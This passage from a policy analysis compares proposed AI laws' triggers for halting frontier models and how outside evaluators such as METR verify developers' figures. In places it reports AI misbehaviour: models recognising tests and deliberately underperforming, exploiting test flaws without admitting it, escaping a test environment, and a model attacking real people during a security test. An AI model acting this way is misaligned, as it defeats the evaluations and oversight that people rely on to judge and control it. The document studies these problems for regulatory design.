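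The June directive is the best argument for going to a judge first, because a court would have made the government present its evidence before anyone lost access. American judges can also issue temporary orders quickly in urgent cases. However, the government would need convincing evidence when it knew least, and the company it wanted to stop would hold most of that evidence. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the government stop the model first and prove its case within weeks. Which approach is better depends on how much damage a model could do while a judge considers the case, compared with how much harm an unjustified shutdown would do.

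The second table sets out who has to prove what. The FRONTIER row again follows the July text.

| | Status | Must or may officials act? | Ground for stopping a model | Who must make the case? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | May | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Model runs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | May | Capability of "catastrophic harm" | Homeland Security | Model runs |
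| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | May | Unacceptable danger before release, or a serious and immediate danger | The developer on safety standards, the government in an emergency | Model runs |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Must approve before release | No approval | The developer | No release |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | May go to court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government | Model runs |
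| EU AI Act | Law | May | Breach of duties or systemic risk | The Commission | Model stays on sale |

None of the American bills is law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By December, the three main bills, FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR, all left stronger state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally signed on to the revised version of the bill he put forward in July.

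## What could a threshold for frontier models measure?

Bank regulators can attach deadlines to a capital ratio because it is a single number that every bank computes under the same rules and that examiners can check against the books. Capital also absorbs losses, so a bank that raises money to move its ratio from 7% to 8% can lose an extra dollar for every $100 of assets before its depositors are at risk, even if 8% is a poor dividing line between sound and unsound banks.

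No indicator for frontier AI absorbs losses as bank capital does. A developer that trims a training run from just above a limit to just below it gets a model almost as dangerous, with no added protection. A badly placed AI threshold therefore does less good than a badly placed capital threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to adapt bank rules to AI but concedes that the analogy has limits. Auditors can check a balance sheet because it has to balance, but no similar constraint applies to a model's capabilities. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend to the system once prevention has failed.

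### Training compute

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold set it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows this figure before training starts, so no other indicator is available earlier.

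The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act decide which models they cover using training compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used 10²⁶. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research ties this number to catastrophic risk. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

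Training compute now works badly even as a rough proxy. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Unless the FRONTIER Act counts operations outside the main training run, its July text would not treat these as frontier models, and officials could not lower the threshold to include them.

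David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes the opposite complaint, that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too low. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and says the threshold could burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both men could be right, and if some leading models need 10²⁷ operations while others need less than 10²⁶, no single figure separates frontier models from the rest.

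One reason is that developers have found other ways to improve models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success). A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more time to reason, which uses computing power after training. Epoch AI, a research group, adds that a model's abilities depend heavily on the tools it can use, such as a coding environment or web search. Epoch AI still thinks compute thresholds have advantages that many alternatives lack.

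Training compute can also be defined in more than one way. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that training after the initial stage takes 10–20% of a model's total compute. If the 9 × 10²⁵ operations above cover only the initial stage, and later training makes up 20% of the total, the full figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model would then exceed a 10²⁶ threshold only if the law counted later training. A law must also specify whether to count failed runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Another question is whether to cover a successor trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. States could answer these questions differently.

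### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies' own safety frameworks rely mainly on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. They come closer than the number of operations to measuring what legislators care about. But companies can change what they promise to do with the results. Early versions of Anthropic's policy contained commitments to pause, and Mehta notes that the February 2026 version replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

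Evaluations require a model to test, so they can only provide a warning later than compute measurements can. Developers can test partly trained models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be determined until training ends.

A model's test result also depends on the test conditions. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will probably fail in a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the thinking time and the tools, and a developer that wanted a low score would ask for tight limits on all three. Models can also recognize tests and hold back, so a score is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of what the model can do. A threshold based on such scores is therefore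 more likely to miss a dangerous model than to flag a safe one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if regulation starts when a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for it. They are discussing which companies a law should cover, but the objection applies more strongly to a trigger that can stop a model. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to test for dangerous properties and treating a missing result as a failed one, much as the FDA can impose a clinical hold when a sponsor has supplied too little evidence.

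### Estimated risk

One argument for measuring risk itself is that a powerful model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them. Ziosi and colleagues follow an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Recent American proposals specify severity. For example, Anthropic's leaked draft bill sets the level at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. The FRONTIER Act sets almost the same level.

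Adding a maximum probability would turn such a definition into a numerical threshold, but evaluators would have to estimate that probability. Suppose they calculate the expected number of catastrophic attacks in a year by multiplying four numbers: the number of people who would try, the share who get past the safeguards, the share of those whom the model helps decisively, and the share who then succeed. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 in either direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about ninefold. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean somewhere between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 110.

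If the legal limit were 1 in 500, this model would pass on the central estimate and fail on the upper one, so the law has to specify which estimate counts. When there is little evidence, using the central estimate makes missed alarms more likely. Using the upper estimate makes false alarms more likely, but it gives the developer a reason to supply data that would narrow the range.

### Dangerous compared with what?

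Some risk assessments consider only a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. This makes sense for a single decision, because stopping a model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this idea by counting a model's help with weapons only if public sources do not offer the same help. If a court treated freely downloadable models as public sources, each new release of such a model could raise the baseline for the next.

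A threshold that measures risk relative to existing models allows small increases to compound. Suppose a rule blocks any model that raises risk by more than 25% over its best rival, and developers take turns releasing models that raise it by 20%. After ten releases, the risk is about 6.2 times the original (1.2¹⁰), and no developer has broken the rule. Whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model, the rule also allows other developers to release riskier ones.

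A legislature could instead compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date. This would reduce the missed alarms that a moving baseline tends to produce, but over time the rule would raise more false alarms by blocking models that added nothing to what people could already do. One compromise is to judge each model by what it adds and also set an absolute limit on the models' combined risk, although that total would be even harder to estimate.

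### Incidents and near misses

Incidents are the only candidate measure that does not depend on a forecast. Bommasani and colleagues recommend systems for reporting them because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every harm, and reports can show where existing regulators have the power to act. California already requires such reports, but they do not trigger restrictions.

An incident reveals a harm only after it has happened, though it may also give early warning of something worse. Near misses, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment without doing damage, give earlier warning. However, a record with no incidents is only weak evidence of safety. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents daily.

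A trigger based on the number of reports can also restrict the wrong company. Suppose a careful developer has 50 near misses and detects 80% of them, while a careless one has 100 and detects 20%. If both report everything they detect, the careful developer reports 40 and the careless one 20, so a trigger set at 30 reports would restrict only the careful one. Gene therapy researchers failed to report most serious events promptly even without such a trigger.

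A trigger based on the type of event would be less sensitive to how hard each company looks. For example, Mehta suggests an industry-wide alert when the same class of jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) works on two or more developers' systems within one reporting period. No single company would see that pattern, so a government office would have to collect the reports.

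### The pace of AI-assisted research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing new AI systems, and a threshold could measure how much they speed up that work. OpenAI already collects relevant figures. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. However, when agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, people had usually stepped in at least once, and researchers delegated little high-level planning.

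No law sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development, although the SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. The share of work that AI does would be a misleading measure. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people. If it takes over 80% of a project, the project needs 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time and runs 3.6 times as fast. At 95%, it needs 14.5% of the time and runs 6.9 times as fast. The extra 15 percentage points nearly double the speed, so a small error in measuring the share could hide a large acceleration.

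Measuring the speed of research directly would avoid this, and METR, an independent evaluator, has attempted it at Anthropic. But the inputs are easy to manipulate. A company can raise or lower its experiments per researcher by changing what it calls an experiment, and it can meet a rule on human involvement by having an employee click "approve". Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work deserves at least as much attention as model performance. Tracking that share would give earlier warning, because research speeds up before the resulting models exist. The main weakness of this approach is false alarms, since faster research may also produce better safeguards.

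### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another number. Language models begin by learning to predict the next token in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use the quality of these predictions as a shared measure of progress. If a model gives the correct token a probability of pᵢ at each of N places in a text it has not seen before, then

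loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower loss and perplexity mean that a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a limit were set 0.05 below the best current model's loss, developers would have more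 than two years to prepare at the old pace but less than four months at the new one.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits would be promises among companies, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

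Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods and data as well as bigger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy.

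Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but objects to basing a limit on loss alone because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores Kaplan used to illustrate this, which come from Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

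| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | 127 |
| o1 | Higher, almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher, roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A threshold between the two loss levels would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. If capability is what matters, the threshold would have produced both a false alarm and a missed alarm.

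Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Banks rarely have such an option, because a bank that reports too little capital invites restrictions. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

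Mowshowitz points out another difficulty with comparisons between companies, which is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, for a total of 100, while model B splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, for a total of 96. B predicts the passage better but has a higher average loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, but it doesn't correct for differences in training data, which can make a model good at predicting one kind of text and mediocre at another.

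It is also unclear what level of loss would be dangerous. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Mowshowitz cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore not have been triggered during most of the progress that followed.

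Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Pachocki's proposal already included "other measurements". Kaplan would add a fully trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would all have to cover unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December.

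### Bank rules for AI models

Mehta's proposal is the most detailed attempt to combine several measurements in the manner of Basel III, the international bank capital standards written after the 2008 crisis. It applies to models that developers use internally and scores each one in three ways.

Effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

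C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry, respectively.

Cumulative red-team hours, or CRTH, measure how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. The score adds up each tester's hours, multiplied by a weight for independence and another for access to the model:

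CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The alignment robustness score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and restrains its use of tools when testers put it under pressure.

An appendix applies the three scores to "Model X", an invented research agent with about 400 users inside a company. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It can use many tools but cannot deploy code on its own, so A is 0.70. It can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so R is 0.15 despite the small number of users. The result is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins.

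But the company has disclosed only part of the agent's access to tools, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta's rule uses the upper values, so developers that disclose less get worse scores. Here, those values give 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
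| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, so it meets neither requirement. The company must disconnect the model from the software pipeline until an independent audit, isolate it from most networks, stop adding users or tools, and pay for more independent testing. Mehta calls such measures "buffers", although they reduce the chance of a loss rather than absorb it.

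#### Testing the formulas

Mehta describes the access weights and every threshold as illustrative, to be calibrated in a pilot. Model X's result depends on these values. If the company's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and the model would pass. With the original weights, it could also pass if the company added about 1,380 hours of in-house testing, a month's work for nine people. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, but an hour of testing that reveals a severe danger would count the same as one that reveals nothing. Mehta gives no formula for the ARS and does not explain how to adjust "effective" compute for more efficient training methods.

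Multiplication creates a different problem when one factor is close to zero. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so its ECAR is tiny, yet its reach could jump within hours if it escaped or someone stole it. Mehta therefore sets a "small floor" under R for models above a certain capability, but doesn't give a figure. A fully autonomous model with Model X's compute would need an R of at least 0.17 to enter the strictest tier, which is higher than Model X's estimated reach. A floor of 0.05 would leave the sealed model far below that tier.

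Autonomy has no floor, so a chatbot without tools that can guide someone through making a weapon has an A near zero and therefore a negligible ECAR, however many people use it. But ECAR is meant to capture misaligned models rather than misuse. Mehta's scheme handles dangerous knowledge through separate reports, and allows controls to be tightened immediately after a failed capability test.

The baseline drifts here too, because A and R are measured relative to the industry's leaders. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader. Model X's autonomy score then halves, and even the cautious version of its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X leaves the strictest tier although it hasn't changed. If every company doubled the autonomy of its models at once, no model's A would change. Mehta regards the moving baseline as an advantage, and adds an index of the whole industry's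 progress that draws on capability tests and benchmarks as well as ECAR. But the official in charge would decide how to respond to that index, so it would not be a predefined trigger.

Mehta acknowledges that companies would try to game all three scores, as banks did with risk weights. In response, the Basel rules stopped banks from using their own models to reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under standard rules. The AI counterpart would be standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and companies would publish both the official score and their own. Mehta also takes seriously the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and presents the scores as measuring tools to be tested in exercises. They are too unfinished to support an order to stop a model.

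### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by covering companies. Their sample clause applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators can understand it without knowing how a model works.

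Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method, or a disloyal employee may sabotage its safety systems. Two models may be harmless separately but dangerous together, if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in internal procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law regulates each drug separately. On this view, prompt corrective action is a better template for AI regulation than the clinical hold.

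McCandlish's disclosure strengthens their case for a spending threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may not cover Anthropic's recent models, but the company would almost certainly exceed $1 billion in annual research spending. A spending threshold would miss a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply or stole one. Companies could also spread their spending across affiliates, so Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for treating closely related firms together.

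Regulators can use a spending threshold to decide which companies must test, report and admit inspectors, but not to decide when to stop a model, because a company that spends $2 billion is not twice as dangerous as one that spends $1 billion. An intervention trigger still needs one of the other indicators and a duty to measure it.

### One indicator or several?

Each candidate leans towards a particular error.

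| Indicator | First available | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Missed alarms for efficient models, false alarms for large harmless ones |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Missed alarms for models that improve through reinforcement learning |
| Capability evaluations | Once there is a model to test | Missed alarms, if testers fail to bring out what it can do |
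| Estimated risk | After evaluations and a study of safeguards | Depends on whether the law uses the central or the upper estimate |
| Pace of AI-assisted research | Before the resulting models exist | False alarms |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Missed alarms |

Combining indicators can help, but the rule for combining them matters as much as the choice of indicators. Suppose that four independent indicators, each right 80% of the time, are applied to the 100 invented models from the start of this reference, of which 5 are dangerous.

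| The trigger fires if | Dangerous models flagged (of 5) | Harmless models flagged (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| A single indicator sounds | 4.0 | 19 |
| Any of the four sounds | 5.0 | 56 |
| At least two sound | 4.9 | 17 |
| At least three sound | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| All four sound | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Acting when any one of the four indicators is met catches nearly every dangerous model but also stops more than half of the harmless ones. Requiring all four misses most dangerous models. Requiring at least three catches slightly more dangerous models than relying on a single indicator, with about a seventh as many false alarms. A legislature could require extra testing when any indicator is met and a suspension when at least three are.

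Voting makes sense only if the indicators measure the same danger. A model that can design a pathogen should not pass because it is bad at hacking, so a law would need a separate trigger for each kind of harm. Averaging has the same flaw, since a good score in one area can offset a very bad one in another. Bank regulators avoid this problem by requiring a bank to pass every capital test.

More indicators also give a company more measures to game, as Goodhart's law would predict, and more grounds to dispute an order in court. The gains in the table shrink if the indicators are wrong about the same models, for instance because a developer keeps poor records. If all four indicators made the same mistakes, requiring three of them would be no better than using one.

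## Who could verify that a threshold has been crossed?

Whichever indicator a legislature chooses, someone has to measure it, someone else has to check the measurement, and an official has to accept the result before any deadline can start. Banks, drug sponsors and AI developers all produce most of their own figures, but oversight of the three differs in what outsiders may inspect and whether anyone must then decide.

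| | Banks | Drug trials | Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the figures | The bank | The sponsor | Mostly the developer |
| Who checks them | Government examiners | FDA reviewers and inspectors | Private evaluators and government institutes |
| What the checkers may see | The bank's books and files, by law | The trial's data and records, by law | What the developer agrees to show |
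| Who sees the result | The regulator; the public sees capital ratios but not examiners' ratings | The FDA and the sponsor | The developer, then the public after redactions |
| Who decides | The regulator | The FDA | No official has a duty to make a finding |

A bank calculates its own capital ratio, but an examiner can pull individual loan files, decide that a loan is bad and make the bank write it down, which lowers the ratio. Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. The largest have permanent teams of examiners, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight biggest banking groups.

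The FDA depends more on the company, which runs the trial itself. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals involved and compare the reported results with patients' records, often after the trial has ended. In the Gelsinger case, they inspected only after the patient had died.

AI developers also run most of the tests on their own models. Some invite private evaluators such as METR, or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests some models before release. California's law follows what the Carnegie Endowment's report on it calls a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies may check it. The same report says the state still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate.

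### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of how well outside checking works. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's risk report, and found the report's own case inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

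Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

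METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its next assessment. Between mid-August and the end of October, it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

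METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger under investigation. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that they cannot check the conclusion themselves. A government examiner could read the unredacted evidence without publishing it.

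#### A factor of 1.97

The redactions mattered because Anthropic was close to the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from inputs such as extra computing power.

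Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

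METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low on 15 July, the date the risk report covered, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. By comparison, a bank regulator normally has 90 days to close a critically undercapitalised bank, and that period starts only once the capital ratio is known. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read its data as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

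"Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described an estimate of 1.97, but it gave the public a misleading impression because it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. Under a legal trigger, developers would have to report the estimate with its margin of error.

### Measurement error at a threshold

METR estimated from Anthropic's index of test scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the interval is treated as a rough statement of probability, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

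The wording of the rule could also have determined whether the threshold was crossed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If a law counted only AI's contribution, a factor of 1.9 would fall to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

An invented test shows how often such errors put a model on the wrong side. Suppose a law is meant to restrict models with a true danger score of 60 or more, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about 95% of readings fall within 10 points of the truth. Of 100 models, 40 have a true score of 45, 30 have 50, 20 have 55, 7 have 60 and 3 have 65. Ten models are therefore dangerous. If the trigger fires at a reading of t, the chance that it fires for a model with a true score of s is

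Φ((s − t) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with a true score of exactly 60 escapes a trigger set at 60 half the time. The legislature can add a safety margin by setting the trigger lower.

| Trigger fires at | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Harmless models stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (no margin) | 4.0 | 4 |
| 55 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 38 |

The first five points of margin add about four false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught, and the next five add about 22. A large margin is therefore hard to justify unless the first consequence is mild, such as further testing.

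A more precise test would help more. If the standard deviation fell to 2.5 points, a trigger at 55 would miss 0.2 dangerous models and stop 11 harmless ones, whereas the test in the table stops 38 harmless models for the same number of misses. But halving a random error takes about four times as many test runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development already put pressure on evaluators.

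Evaluators must also report every run. With the trigger at 55, a model whose true score is 60 has a 16% chance of scoring below it on one test. If the developer could run the test five times and submit only the lowest score, the chance would be 58% (1 − 0.84⁵).

### When a model recognises a test

More test runs don't help if every run errs in the same direction. Suppose models hold back when they recognise a test, which makes every score five points too low. The trigger at 55 then works like an accurate trigger at 60, and misses four dangerous models instead of about one.

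Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it can do.

A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic reported a narrower measure for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models, readings of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the results, or in which direction. Without that estimate,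 nobody can correct the scores.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers reduced the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. If this holds generally, alignment tests make models look safer than they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

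Capability tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, describes the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it. A model may also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Every model that AISI examined for such cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore need to examine how a model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

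Bad behaviour in an alignment test should count for more than good behaviour, so a failed test could help to justify a restriction, while a passed one is a weak reason to lift it. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model appears to think the situation is unreal.

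### Auditors whom developers pay

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on licensed private verifiers. The six signatories of the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

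An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. It also calls for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A legislature could, for example, charge developers a levy and let a public body choose the auditor, so that developers would still pay for audits but could not reward leniency.

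An evaluator that takes no fee can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

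METR's record is partial evidence against the first charge. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the company's account of the threshold in November, both of which a captured evaluator would have had reason to avoid. But neither finding stopped a model or prevented a product launch, so the record doesn't show how METR would act if its findings could do so.

A strict ban on personal ties would also exclude many of the people who understand the technology. The field is small. Since working on the Carnegie report on California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Waiting periods and disclosure seem more practical than a ban.

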